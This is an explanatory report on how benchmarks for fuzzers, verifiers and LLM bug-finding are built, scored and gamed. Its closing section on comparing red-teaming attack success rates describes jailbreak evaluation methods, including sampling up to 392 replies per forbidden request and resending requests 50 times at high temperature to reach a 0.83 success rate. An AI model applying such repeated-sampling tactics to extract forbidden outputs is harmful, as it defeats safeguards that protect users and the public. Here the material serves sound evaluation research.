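Generated programs can help explain why a fuzzer does well, but they are less useful for predicting how often it will. Real programs combine many features, and most of FeatureBench's bugs took only seconds or minutes to find. Miao and colleagues were partly trying to explain why AFL++ beat Honggfuzz on *bloaty* but lost to it on *proj4*, a library for map coordinates. They showed that depth can reverse the order of these two fuzzers, but not that it caused the reversal between *bloaty* and *proj4*.

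### Agreement between halves of a suite

Nobody can test a fuzzer on every program, so researchers need a way to tell whether their suite is large enough. Madadi, Lee and colleagues borrow a method from psychology in *In Bugs We Trust?* (July 2026). To check whether a questionnaire measures something consistently, psychologists split its questions into two halves and see whether people who score high on one half also score high on the other. Madadi and colleagues likewise divide a suite's programs at random into two equal halves, rank the fuzzers on each half and measure how well the two rankings agree.

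Agreement is measured by rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. For example, if one half ranks four fuzzers A, B, C, D and the other ranks them B, A, C, D, the agreement is 0.8. A single split might be unusual, for instance if most of the bugs end up in one half, so the team averages the agreement over up to 10,000 random splits.

They applied this to Böhme and colleagues' FuzzBench data, which covers nine fuzzers and 16 programs, and to a new experiment with eight fuzzers on Magma. Both had 20 trials of 23 hours. The Magma experiment has 18 targets because some of its nine programs have several entry points for a fuzzer.

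| Measure of success | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage in both halves | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs in both halves | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage in one half, bugs in the other | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Rankings by coverage were much more consistent than rankings by bugs. On FuzzBench, the fuzzer that found the most bugs in one half of the programs often came fourth to sixth in the other. With only one program in each half, the agreement between bug rankings was 0.07, so the ranking on one program barely predicted the ranking on another. Bug rankings were more consistent on Magma, probably because its builders had filled it with known bugs.

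The last row matters most for choosing a measure. Coverage predicted which fuzzers would find the most bugs in other programs better than bug counts did on FuzzBench, and about as well on Magma. Böhme worked on both this study and an earlier one, which found that coverage and bug counts often rank fuzzers differently. The new study suggests that part of this disagreement came from unstable bug rankings, and it strengthens the case for reporting coverage alongside bugs.

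These figures understate the reliability of a full suite, because each half has only half the programs. Psychologists correct for this with the Spearman–Brown formula, which divides twice the agreement by one plus the agreement. Madadi and colleagues mention the formula but don't use it. It would raise the figure for bugs from 0.37 to 0.54 on FuzzBench and from 0.60 to 0.75 on Magma. FuzzBench's bug ranking would still be unreliable, but Magma's would look fairly reliable.

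Agreement between the two halves also depends on which fuzzers are compared. In the Magma coverage rankings, AFL++, MOpt, Honggfuzz and SymCC nearly always took the top four places, and the other four fuzzers took the bottom four. Rankings from two halves can agree well just because the same strong group is above the same weak group in both, even if the order within each group is close to random. A researcher comparing a new variant of AFL++ with AFL++ itself should expect less agreement. Ties can further reduce agreement in the bug rankings, since fuzzers often find the same small number of bugs and the team broke such ties at random.

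### Dividing a fixed budget

Coverage rankings also settle sooner than bug rankings. They agreed with the 23-hour rankings at a level of 0.9 after one hour on FuzzBench and an hour and a half on Magma. Bug rankings took 21 hours on FuzzBench and almost 20 on Magma to reach that level. Early results also vary less between runs. On the two programs for which Zhang and colleagues plotted the variation in executions, it was lowest in the first 15 minutes and rose steeply over the next two hours.

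But agreement with the 23-hour ranking is useful only if that ranking is stable. In *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran nine fuzzers for 72 hours on 18 FuzzBench programs. They model a fuzzer as a random process that moves from one input to the next, and measure the fraction of executions that trigger a bug. In the model, this fraction approaches a long-run value, which they have to estimate from the bugs that all the fuzzers found. A run is long enough when the fraction is acceptably close to that value.

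By this standard, many fuzzers needed 24 hours on FFmpeg, and even 47 hours were not enough on HarfBuzz. This supports choosing the run length separately for each program. However, the measure shares a weakness with crash counts when used to rank fuzzers. It is defined over all executions that trigger a bug, including repeats, so a fuzzer could score well by hitting the same easy bug repeatedly.

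Xu and colleagues also found that five trials led to much the same conclusions about the fuzzers as 20. This is compatible with the far larger numbers from Zhang and colleagues, because five trials may be enough to rank clearly different fuzzers correctly, while confirming a small difference between similar ones can take hundreds.

A group with 55,200 CPU hours could run 24-hour trials of five fuzzers, with either 20 trials per fuzzer on each of 23 programs or ten on each of 46. Both plans have the same total number of runs, so the randomness of individual runs affects the overall average about equally. The second plan halves the variance that comes from the choice of programs, so it is better for finding out which fuzzer does best across software in general. But ten trials can detect only large differences on any one program, so a group that wants to know on which programs its fuzzer wins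 would do better with 20.

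## How does SV-COMP keep a shared collection fair?

Fuzzing researchers usually run their own comparisons, even on a shared suite. In SV-COMP, developers submit their tools to the organisers, who run them all under the same conditions once a year. The contest compares verifiers rather than fuzzers, so fuzzing researchers couldn't adopt its rules unchanged. But over 15 contests, the organisers have had to deal with several of the problems described above, such as unequal computing time and targets that suit one tool.

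The 2026 contest had 36,402 C tasks and 1,731 Java tasks. In each task, a tool must determine whether a program has a certain property, and the expected answer is "true" if it does and "false" if it doesn't. The C tasks cover six properties, such as never making an invalid memory access. In the SV-COMP (2026) results, the expected answer is true for 24,567 of the C tasks and false for the other 11,835.

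### From submission to final score

Suppose someone contributes the toy image parser from the first section, with the property that every memory access is valid. The expected answer is false, because the parser can write past the end of its memory. A verifier has to consider every possible picture, so the contributor replaces the code that reads the file with calls to a special function that can return any value. The contributor then proposes the task in a public repository, where anyone can inspect it and suggest corrections.

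For the 2026 contest, the deadline for new tasks was 21 October 2025 and the training runs started three days later, according to SV-COMP's *Community Meetings*. During training, the organisers run each tool on the tasks and show everyone the results. If a verifier returns "true" for the parser, its developers can submit a fixed version or report a problem with the task. The organisers freeze the tasks about two weeks before training ends. They then run all the tools again and ask the teams to check the results.

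Teams can still challenge a task at this point. The memory safety property has three parts, and SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* for the 2024 contest allows a faulty program to violate only one of them. A team might notice that the parser also leaks memory, which would break this rule. If the contributor repairs the program after the freeze, the organisers mark the task as void and leave it out of the scores. In 2026 they did this with 121 C tasks and 47 Java tasks.

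A team gains if the organisers void a task on which it lost points, so it has a reason to check those tasks most closely. A jury of the two chairs and a representative of each registered tool helps the organisers settle disputes, so a team's rivals have a say in whether its complaint is justified.

### Points and penalties

| Verifier's answer | Program has the property | Program violates it |
|---|---|---|
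| "True" | +2 | −32 |
| "False" | −16 | +1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

SV-COMP gives a verifier 2 points for each correct proof and subtracts 32 for each wrong one. A verifier with 100 correct proofs and seven wrong ones therefore scores −24, less than a tool that never answered. A correct proof earns twice as many points as a correct bug report because the organizers expect proofs to be harder. They made the penalties large so that a tool that guessed at random would finish below zero.

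A wrong answer of either kind loses 16 times as many points as a correct answer of that kind earns. A tool therefore gains from answering, on average, only if its chance of being right is above 16/17, or about 94%. The leading tools are far more reliable than that. UAutomizer, which won the overall ranking for C, earned points on 16,550 tasks and gave ten wrong answers.

This strictness suits people who need reliable proofs, but it can be too harsh for other purposes. Infer, an older entry that the organisers reran for comparison, scored −131,447 on the tasks about whether a program can reach an error. A programmer who can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds might still find such a tool useful.

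### Large and small categories

The organisers sort the tasks into categories and combine these into larger groups. If they simply added up the points, the largest categories would decide the result. They calculate a group's score like this instead:

(s₁/n₁ + … + sₖ/nₖ) × (n₁ + … + nₖ)/k

Here, s is a verifier's points in a category, n is the number of tasks in that category, and k is the number of categories. The formula adds up each category's average points per task, then multiplies the sum by the average number of tasks per category. The next table applies it to two categories, one with 10 tasks and one with 90, where every program in both is correct.

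| | Proofs in the small category | Proofs in the large category | Plain total | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 10 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 110 | (20/10 + 90/90) × 50 = 150 |
| Verifier B | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 180 | (0/10 + 180/90) × 50 = 100 |

Verifier B has the higher plain total, but the formula ranks A first because it did well in both categories.

The same thing happened at the top of the 2026 ranking. CPAchecker, which came second, earned points on 21,632 tasks, over 5,000 more than UAutomizer, and gave only four wrong answers. If the points had simply been added up, it would have beaten UAutomizer by about 35,500 to 28,000. But that lead comes entirely from one category, Hardness, which contains 6,789 correct programs. CPAchecker scored 8,628 points there and UAutomizer scored 664, and the formula kept that one category from outweighing all the others.

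It also gives very small categories a lot of influence. In the group of tasks from real software, a category of eight large device drivers counts as much as one with 2,318 tasks. Mopsa won this group with 2,746 points to Symbiotic's 2,614, and it proved seven of the eight large drivers correct. If it had proved two fewer, Symbiotic would have won, so the order of the top two means little.

### Witnesses

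A verifier can give the right answer by luck or for a bad reason, so SV-COMP asks for a witness, a machine-readable justification that another tool can check. For the toy parser, a violation witness would show how to reach the faulty write, for example with a three-by-three picture, a compression byte of 1 and a repeat count of 10. If the programmer had added the missing check, a correctness witness might state that the number of pixels written never exceeds the space reserved for them. Confirming such a fact can be much easier than discovering it.

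Separate tools, called validators, check the witnesses. Where the contest requires a witness, the verifier earns points only if at least one validator confirms the witness. A validator has 90 seconds of processor time for a violation witness and five minutes for a correctness witness, while the verifier had 15 minutes to solve the task. Beyer and Strejček explain that the limit for correctness witnesses was also 15 minutes until the organisers cut it in 2026 to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem.

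A verifier can answer correctly and still get no points if no validator confirms its witness. In the group about reaching errors, ESBMC-kind gave 9,729 correct answers and CPAchecker gave 8,418, but CPAchecker won and ESBMC-kind came second. No validator confirmed the witness for 2,456 of ESBMC-kind's answers, compared with 365 of CPAchecker's. The fault could lie in ESBMC-kind's witnesses or in the validators. CPAchecker also competes as a validator, which may help its score as a verifier if it handles its own witnesses especially well.

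The organisers can't yet require witnesses for many proofs, including all proofs of memory safety and most proofs about multi-threaded programs, because the formats or the validators don't support them. A verifier then gets two points for correctly answering "true", and only the penalties discourage guessing. They don't discourage it enough when nearly all the programs in a category are correct. In one category, verifiers check whether arithmetic in multi-threaded programs can overflow, and 660 of the 668 programs are correct. A tool that always answered "true" would score 1,064 there (1,320 minus 256 in penalties), more than all but two of the real entrants. It would still win no medal, because the organisers award medals only for groups of categories, and its score for this group would be far below zero.

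### A vote in place of an expected answer

Validators compete in their own ranking, so the organisers need to know which witnesses are sound. In 2026 the validators checked 229,118 witnesses from C verifiers and 135 written by hand. If a verifier gave the wrong answer, its witness must also be wrong, but a right answer can come with a faulty justification, so most witnesses have no expected verdict.

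For these, the organisers count the validators' decisions as votes. To settle the verdict, at least two validators must reach a decision, and at least 75% of those must agree. A vote of two to one falls short, so the witness is void. Developers can challenge the outcome, and the organisers drop the witness if the challenge convinces the community.

Agreement among validators is weaker evidence than ground truth. If three validators misinterpret C in the same way, they will outvote a fourth that is right, and the fourth will lose points. Beyer and Strejček acknowledge that, for this reason, the published numbers of validator mistakes may not be completely objective. The vote doesn't affect the verifiers' scores, because a verifier needs only one confirmation.

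Test-Comp, the sister contest for test generators, can check most claims more directly, because a test is an input that the organisers can run. A useless test loses no points and no score can fall below zero, so a generator can guess as often as its time allows. Coverage is harder to measure, because different tools can give different figures for the same tests. Beyer therefore measures each set of tests in five ways and uses the highest score. This keeps a generator's score from dropping when one measuring tool misses some of its coverage, but a tool that overcounts would inflate the score.

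### Equal conditions

Every run of a verifier gets four processor cores, 15 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes of processor time on identical machines at LMU Munich. The time limit is shared across the cores, so a tool that keeps all four busy uses up its time four times as fast as one that uses a single core. These limits prevent some tools from getting more computing power than others, a problem Schloegel and colleagues found in some fuzzing papers, but they can't equalise the number of people who work on each tool.

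Each team must publish an archived copy of its tool under a licence that lets anyone rerun it and publish the results. The tasks also have open licences, which must permit commercial use so that companies can take part. Beyer reports that Zenodo, which stores the archives, now lets users replace files within 30 days of publication, so the archives are less permanent than the organisers once assumed. He suggests also recording a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

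Teams can't improve their score by leaving out their weak categories. If a team enters a group, the organisers run its tool on every category in that group. The team can ask them to hide a poor result, but SV-COMP's *Submission* explains that the hidden score still counts towards the group's total.

The organisers also exclude meta verifiers from the ranking. A meta verifier combines existing verifiers, typically by choosing which one to run, and a component could have produced each of its answers alone. If meta verifiers could win medals, a team might get the credit for other people's work. CoOpeRace scored highest for detecting data races (conflicting accesses to the same memory by different threads), but it has no rank because it is a meta verifier. SMT-COMP, a contest for tools that solve logical formulas, is stricter and mostly bars entrants that run several solvers on the same problem.

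Older tools whose teams no longer take part are also unranked, but they are useful baselines. One of them, VeriAbsL, had the best score in the group about reaching errors, with 14,404, but the gold medal went to CPAchecker, with 12,866.

The organisers also have a conflict of interest. Beyer has co-written papers on CPAchecker and Strejček on Symbiotic, which came second and third overall. Public archives let rivals rerun the experiments and find mistakes. It is harder to tell whether the choice of categories favours anyone, because there is no neutral set of categories to compare it with. In 2026, at least, the weighting worked against CPAchecker.

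### Tuning to public tasks

The most obvious objection to SV-COMP is that teams see the tasks and expected answers in advance. They also get repeated feedback. In 2026 the organisers carried out about 7.5 million verification runs during training, seven times as many as in the final round. A team can keep whichever settings score best on these programs, even if those settings make the tool worse on others.

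SV-COMP's stated reason for training is that C is not completely specified, so two experts can disagree about what a program is supposed to do. A team that first saw such a program in the final round might lose points for a reasonable interpretation. Training gives everyone a chance to agree on the meaning beforehand. Contests for logic solvers don't have this problem because their formulas have an exact meaning.

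The rules also limit how closely developers can tune a tool to the tasks. Each verifier must use the same set of parameters for every task. It may not choose settings based on a program's name, hash or category, or recognise a task from the names inside the code. The organisers may rename variables to enforce this. A verifier may still check which standard functions a program calls, for example to switch methods when the program starts several threads.

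These rules make it hard for a tool to look up answers, but they don't stop developers from tuning their tools by trial and error. The reply about C is a good reason to discuss tasks in advance, but it doesn't rule out a small hidden set. The organisers could void any hidden task whose meaning is disputed, as they already do with tasks that need late repairs. The Model Checking Contest's *Rules for the MCC’2026* provides a partial precedent, since the organisers publish no answer files for that year's "surprise" models.

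The effect of tuning on the scores is unclear. One possible sign of it is the low scores on Intel's security firmware, a category that grew from 146 tasks in 2025 to 836 in 2026. The best score was 71 out of a possible 1,014. We would expect a poor result if the tools had been tuned to older tasks, but the firmware may simply be harder. It also relies on a function that the contest had only just introduced and that the organisers are still encouraging developers to support.

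### Artificial programs and wrong answers

Many of the programs are examples rather than software that anyone would use. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* describes most categories as collections of "academic" or synthesised examples. About 45% of the C tasks come from Hardness and Juliet, a collection of short programs that illustrate common programming errors. The group meant to represent real software contains 4,394 tasks, or 12%.

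Success on the artificial programs is a poor guide to success on the real ones. UAutomizer won overall but scored only 730 of a possible 7,140 points on real software, while Mopsa won that group with 2,746. A developer who wants to verify a device driver should therefore look at the results for drivers instead of the overall ranking. The organisers say they want more industrial tasks, and the Intel firmware is part of that effort. For Java, they have added programs using a tool that collects real projects from GitHub.

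The expected answers can also be wrong. The share of void tasks gives a rough idea of how often serious problems are found late, although some tasks become void for other reasons. It was 0.3% for C and 2.6% for Java. Among the data-race tasks in C, it was 4.3% (44 of 1,030).

Teams are most likely to notice a wrong answer in the collection when they lose points because of it. If a task wrongly lists a faulty program as correct, a verifier that finds the fault loses 16 points, and its developers have a good reason to complain. If no verifier solves the task, nobody has that reason, but the error doesn't affect the ranking either. A mistake is harmful when the contributor and several verifiers share it, because those verifiers earn points for a wrong answer and their results appear to confirm it.

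## How do shared suites go out of date?

SV-COMP's organisers correct and extend their collection every year, but Magma had no such routine. Its list of bugs stayed the same from 2021, when version 1.2 came out, until 2025, although 14 papers used the suite in 2024 and another 14 in 2025. Meanwhile, its nine programs kept changing, because Hazimeh and colleagues had deliberately chosen software that people were still developing.

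### Repairing Magma

Magma restores each bug with a patch that edits a particular place in the source code. If developers later rewrite the surrounding code, the patch no longer fits. When Hazimeh and colleagues updated the suite in 2025, they found that code changes had broken 57 of its 138 bugs. They also found 246 new entries for Magma's programs in the public vulnerability catalogue.

Anyone can still download version 1.2 and compare two fuzzers fairly on the old programs. But the result is becoming less relevant to the software people now use, and the old suite would eventually have stopped working with new fuzzers.

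For version 1.3, the team moved the programs and fuzzers to recent releases and repaired the broken patches where they could. They retired 11 bugs, which left 127. They also wrote tools to automate part of the next update and added a mode for collecting inputs that prove a bug can be triggered. In 24-hour tests, AFL++ triggered 40 bugs, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. Together they reached 77 of the 127 bugs and triggered 43. They triggered 34% of the bugs carried over from older versions, the same share as in the whole suite, so the repaired bugs seem about as usable as the rest. Some of the bugs that no fuzzer triggered may be impossible to trigger, as in the original suite.

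The new total equals the old 138 minus the 11 retired bugs, which suggests that none of the 246 newer vulnerabilities was added. Version 1.3 therefore tests fuzzers on recent programs, but apparently not on recent kinds of mistake. Its scores also can't be compared with those from version 1.2, and researchers may not notice which version a paper used. HexHive's *Getting started* still tells new users to download version 1.2.1.

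People on short stays have done much of the upkeep. The 2025 paper has one author who worked on Magma as an exchange student and another who did so as an intern, and the two lead authors have since left for companies. In *Maintaining Magma*, a post on the Laidlaw Scholars Network, a student describes a summer spent looking for inputs that trigger the bugs and removing bugs that nothing could trigger. The accompanying poster of the same title, by Vaccino, Liu and Payer, lists finishing the collection of triggering inputs as future work.

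Keeping an old bug working as a program changes can take far longer than adding it, which HexHive put at under 1.8 hours. *In the Magma chamber* (2025), another version of the study by Riom and colleagues described earlier, reports that porting 32 bugs by hand took more than a year. Finding one change that blocked an old bug could take a week. Reversing the fixes automatically with Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, failed on the latest version of every project. Undoing many later changes can also damage the program. With one bug restored, the programming language Lua failed most of its own tests.

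*In the Magma chamber* suggests revising the suite every year, dropping bugs that need too many changes and replacing them with new ones. The catalogue had gained 68 entries for libTIFF and 27 for libxml2 since 2021, so there are plenty of candidates.

Unlike a broken patch, a harness, the short piece of code that passes a fuzzer's input to the program, can lose its value without any visible error. Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*, followed 342 OSS-Fuzz projects for up to eight years. Most harnesses held up well, but about 5% lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. The developers of cURL, a tool for transferring data, learned from a 2024 security review that they had accidentally cut their fuzzing coverage drastically some time before. Magma and FuzzBench rely on harnesses like these,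 so after an update their maintainers need to check coverage as well as whether the program still builds.

### Tuning to the suite

A suite will go out of date even if its software never changes, because developers learn from their scores. The slides for a keynote talk by Böhme (2025), *Benchmarks Are Our Measure of Progress* (the full title adds "Or are they?"), describe how researchers usually treat a higher score on a few representative programs as progress.

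*Adversarial Benchmarking* (Böhme, 2026), a paper for his next keynote, explains what can go wrong when a maintainer tests every possible improvement to a tool on the same programs and keeps the changes that raise the score. The tests stop being independent of the tool because earlier results have shaped it. The tool's score on those programs can keep rising while its score on a hidden suite, built in the same way, stays level or falls.

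Suppose a maintainer tries 20 changes that have no effect, and chance shifts each measured score by about one percentage point. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to add 1.9 points. More trials of each change would shrink this error, but they wouldn't show whether a change helps only on the suite's programs, perhaps by handling a quirk of one file format.

Developers can tune to the seeds as well. *Green Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2023) criticises FuzzBench for starting from the same seeds every time, and combines each of its own programs with 100 different seeds. That makes it harder to tune a fuzzer to one starting point, though the programs stay the same.

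The standard remedy in machine learning is to separate the examples used for development from those used for the final test. Fuzzer developers could likewise experiment on one set of programs and leave another untouched until the final comparison. But if they see their score on the second set after every change, they will start tuning to that set too.

Böhme points to the "reusable holdout", a method that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2015 to slow this down. The organiser compares a tool's score on the development set with its score on the hidden set. If the two roughly agree, the developer sees only the development score; otherwise, the developer sees the hidden score with random noise added. Either way, each test reveals little about the hidden examples. The method suits data sets with thousands of examples better than a suite of 20 programs, where the noise needed to protect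 the hidden set could mask the differences between fuzzers. Replacing the test programs regularly would be simpler, and OSS-Fuzz has many to choose from.

It is unclear how much tuning has affected fuzzing results. FuzzBench's users were discussing the problem publicly by August 2022, according to the references in *Fuzzing*. But Böhme gives no example of a fuzzer that improved on a public suite and got worse on a hidden one.

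### Why has AFL++ stopped improving?

Tuning does not seem very effective, because AFL++'s coverage scores have reached the plateau described earlier instead of continuing to climb. Some techniques did help in isolation. *A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026), which reported that plateau, also found one in LibAFL and in Fuzzilli, the fuzzer for JavaScript engines. *Open Challenges in the Field of Fuzzing* (Schiller, 2026) appears to summarise the same work and adds that some newer versions of AFL++ did worse than older ones.

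Part of the explanation may be that few published ideas reach the tool. The review surveyed 405 papers and found 60 that extended AFL or AFL++. Little of this work was added to the original fuzzers, mainly because the results could not be reproduced, the code needed complex extra software or the practical benefit was small.

The targets could also be responsible, if fuzzers have already reached nearly all the code they can. *FuzzPilot* (2026) gives an example from cJSON, a small library for reading the JSON data format. Plain AFL++ reached 269 edges in all five of its four-hour runs. A version with help from a language model reached 269 in four runs and 266 in the fifth. No fuzzer could have shown a higher final score there. The harness can limit coverage in this way even when the program contains much more code. Görz and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a lasting plateau often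 comes from a harness that keeps the fuzzer out of deeper parts of the program.

Exhausted targets can't be the whole explanation, because fuzzers with different guidance have found many bugs in old programs. *StorFuzz* (Weiß, Holl and Borgolte, 2026) tracks the values that a program writes to memory as well as the code it runs, so it can keep an input that stores a new kind of value even if the input reaches no new code. Borgolte reports in a talk, *Who the Fuzz Cares About Code Coverage?* (2026), that StorFuzz found 50 new bugs in seven OSS-Fuzz projects, including one that had been in the media player VLC since 2011. StorFuzz also covered more code, although that was not its aim.

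Schiller got an improvement much more simply, by restarting the fuzzer periodically. A fuzzer normally discards an input that covers nothing new, even if mutating that input would have reached code that mutating its saved inputs can't. After a restart, it may keep a different input and reach more code.

Borgolte blames the coverage measure. Fuzzers are designed to maximise coverage, and researchers also score them by it, so a weakness in the measure affects both the search and the score. He co-created StorFuzz, so he has an interest in this diagnosis, but the 50 bugs support it. His evidence comes from single runs, in which coverage flattens after about 48 hours. The AFL++ review compares versions released over several years, so the two plateaus could have different causes.

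The review measured progress by coverage, so newer versions of AFL++ may have become better at triggering bugs without scoring higher. Zhang and colleagues also warn that coverage distinguishes fuzzers less well as it approaches its limit in long runs. Researchers could test these explanations by running old and new versions on programs the developers had never used, and measuring both coverage and bugs triggered. If the newer versions did better, the old targets or the coverage measure had hidden their progress.

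For now, the evidence suggests that the cause lies in the tools as well as the targets. StorFuzz and the restarts show that there was more to find in well-tested programs. The result for Fuzzilli also supports this, because fuzzers are unlikely to have exhausted JavaScript engines, which are large and keep gaining new code.

### Tools that may have read the answers

A classical fuzzer starts with its seeds and gets any other information about the target by running or analysing it. Its developers may have read the bug reports behind a suite, and could add a bug-revealing input to the seeds or a special rule to the fuzzer's code, but other researchers can inspect the seeds and the code.

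A language model is trained on a large amount of public text, which may include a suite's bug reports, fixes and even crashing inputs. If that text included a report that the toy image parser doesn't check its repeat count, the model could write a crashing file at the first attempt. This would show that the model had memorized the bug, not that it could find an unknown one. Nobody can search a model's parameters for the report as they can search a folder of seeds.

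*Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) has already used FuzzBench, a public suite, to evaluate fuzzers that rely on a language model to guide how they mutate inputs. It measured coverage, and a model that has memorized one bug gains little coverage from it. Memorization matters more on suites that count known bugs. *In the Magma chamber* found public inputs that trigger 32 of Magma's bugs. Magma's maintainers are collecting inputs that will help prove its bugs are real, but if they publish the collection, later models may learn from it how to trigger those bugs.

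Magma's canaries leak the answers even more directly, because a tool that reads source code can see each bug's location and trigger condition. To prevent this, researchers would need separate copies of the program for testing and scoring, as in RevBugBench.

### FuzzingBrain-Bench

In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026) present a suite designed for language models. They chose published bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, projects' own channels and two of the team's earlier bug-finding systems. For each report, they packaged the faulty version of the program with its harness and sanitizer, then ran the reported input three times. They kept the bug only if all three runs crashed in the same way. This left 77 challenges, 68 in C or C++ and nine in Java, from 43 open-source projects.

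The team then removed the crashing input, the bug report and the history of code changes. The model can read the source code and submit inputs, but has no internet access. It can't run a fuzzer directly on the graded program, because the team wanted the score to reflect understanding rather than fuzzing time. Each attempt ends after 100 turns or 30 minutes.

In other suites, such as CyberGym, the model must trigger one named bug. An input counts only if it crashes the program before the fix but not after it, so a crash from a different bug doesn't count. FuzzingBrain-Bench counts any distinct crash outside the harness, so it doesn't rely on the developers' fix, which may be incomplete.

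A crash's signature consists of the type of fault and up to three function names from the call stack. It counts if three runs all produce the same signature. A model's points for a challenge are

min(3, number of signatures) × difficulty

where difficulty runs from 1 to 5. Sheng and colleagues ran three of Anthropic's Claude models once each on the full suite:

| Model | Challenges with a crash | Score out of 579 | Score without the limit of three | Median turns |
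|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 60 | 196 | 261 | 51 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 156 | 204 | 100 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 58 | 65 | 100 |

The scores look low partly because of how the team rated difficulty. A challenge is rated 1 if all three models crashed it and 5 if none did. The 13 challenges that no model crashed are worth 195 points, which none of these models could have earned. Opus scored 51% of the remaining 384. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that rating difficulty this way is circular and plan to use a wider group of models. Scores also depend on how long a model keeps searching. Opus often stopped early despite instructions to continue, and Sonnet scored slightly higher than Opus on the easier challenges.

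Crash signatures can overcount bugs for the same reason as the stack hashes that Klees and colleagues tested. Opus produced 11 signatures on one challenge from FlatBuffers, a library for storing data, and nobody has established how many bugs they represent. The limit of three reduces the overcounting, but one bug can still earn triple points.

Whether a crash counts can also depend on luck. One model twice submitted the same file to a challenge based on the image software ImageMagick. The file made a group of functions call each other until the stack overflowed, which could happen in any of them. The first time, all three runs gave the same signature, so the crash counted. The second time, they gave two different signatures, so it would not have counted.

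A model may have seen the bug reports in training even though the package omits them, and Sheng and colleagues did not test for this. The labels hide each bug's identity but include the project's name, as in *libpng-01*, so a model can still identify the program it is attacking. Recalling one report is less useful because the scoring counts any crash and requires three signatures for full points. However, the programs are old versions, so the other crashes may also come from bugs that have since been reported and fixed.

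To check whether a model benefits from having seen a suite's bugs in training, evaluators could compare its results on bugs published before and after its training cutoff, with the two sets matched for difficulty as closely as possible. New bug reports would give a cleaner test, but only until they enter a later model's training data.

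## When can red-teaming success rates be compared?

Suppose a new red-teaming tool succeeds on 65% of a list of forbidden requests and an older one succeeds on 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates (ASRs) like these often can't show that the new tool is better. They compare them to survival rates in a medical trial, where 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Those rates wouldn't show that the new treatment is better if the researchers had followed the first group for two years and the second for three.

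In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that a measured number is meant to estimate. In the trial, it might be the share of all such patients who would survive for three years. For a red-teaming tool, it is the probability of success on a request, which depends on what counts as success, what population of requests the list represents, and what the tool is allowed to do, including how many attempts it gets.

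Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The estimands must be comparable, so that a difference between them would mean that one tool is more effective or one model less safe. Each ASR must also be a valid measurement of its estimand, which requires suitable requests and an accurate judge. Running more trials reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct a failure of either condition.

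### One reply against 392

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced a tool called Generation Exploitation and reported an attack success rate of 0.89 on the model Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for an established tool, GCG. But for each request, they collected one reply to GCG's final prompt and 392 replies with their own tool, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge to assess.

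Even if each reply has only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent replies have a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of including at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using the prompts it generated on the way to its final one. Without such a test, it is unclear which tool is more effective.

Fuzzing researchers have made the same mistake on a smaller scale, as in the paper in which the new fuzzer ran on twice as many processor cores as the others. The mistake may be harder to notice in red-teaming papers, because "attack success rate" sounds like a share of attempts but usually means a share of requests. More specific labels are also ambiguous. In some papers, "Top-1" means that at least one attempt on a request succeeded, while in another it means the success rate of the best prompt template across all requests.

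Extra attempts also help some tools more than others. Suppose tool A has a 20% chance of success on every request, while tool B always succeeds on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest. With one attempt per request, both have an ASR of 20%. With ten attempts, A's ASR rises to 89% and B's stays at 20%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they examined the settings that Huang's team had varied. One of these is temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each setting. The chance that a single reply succeeded stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with temperature. Raising the temperature made success less likely on many requests, but it gave others that had almost no chance of success a small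 one, which was enough to produce a success within 49 attempts.

The order of two tools can therefore depend on the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe a tool that was behind another on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini but ahead by the fifteenth. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, this gives

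ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

where C and α depend on the tool, the target, the judge and the requests. If α is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the number of attempts halves the share of requests on which the tool fails. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Evaluators could use such a curve to compare tools at a budget they can't afford to test, though they would have to fit it again for each new target or judge.

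### Asking again as a baseline

A red-teaming tool that gets 50 attempts should at least do better than sending the same request 50 times, which is the simplest way to use those attempts. But researchers have often compared such tools with a single unmodified request. Junjie Chu and colleagues did this in a comparison of 17 tools, which had about 50 attempts each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, unmodified requests had an attack success rate of 0.31, and the best tool reached 0.88.

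Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of Chu's 160 requests to the same model 50 times, at a temperature of 2.0, and got an attack success rate of 0.83. Most of the other tools in the original comparison had scored below 0.6. The new figure isn't directly comparable with the old ones because Chouldechova's team used a different judge, although they expect the two judges to agree in most cases. The high temperature also calls for caution because it can produce garbled text that a judge might mistake for a harmful answer.

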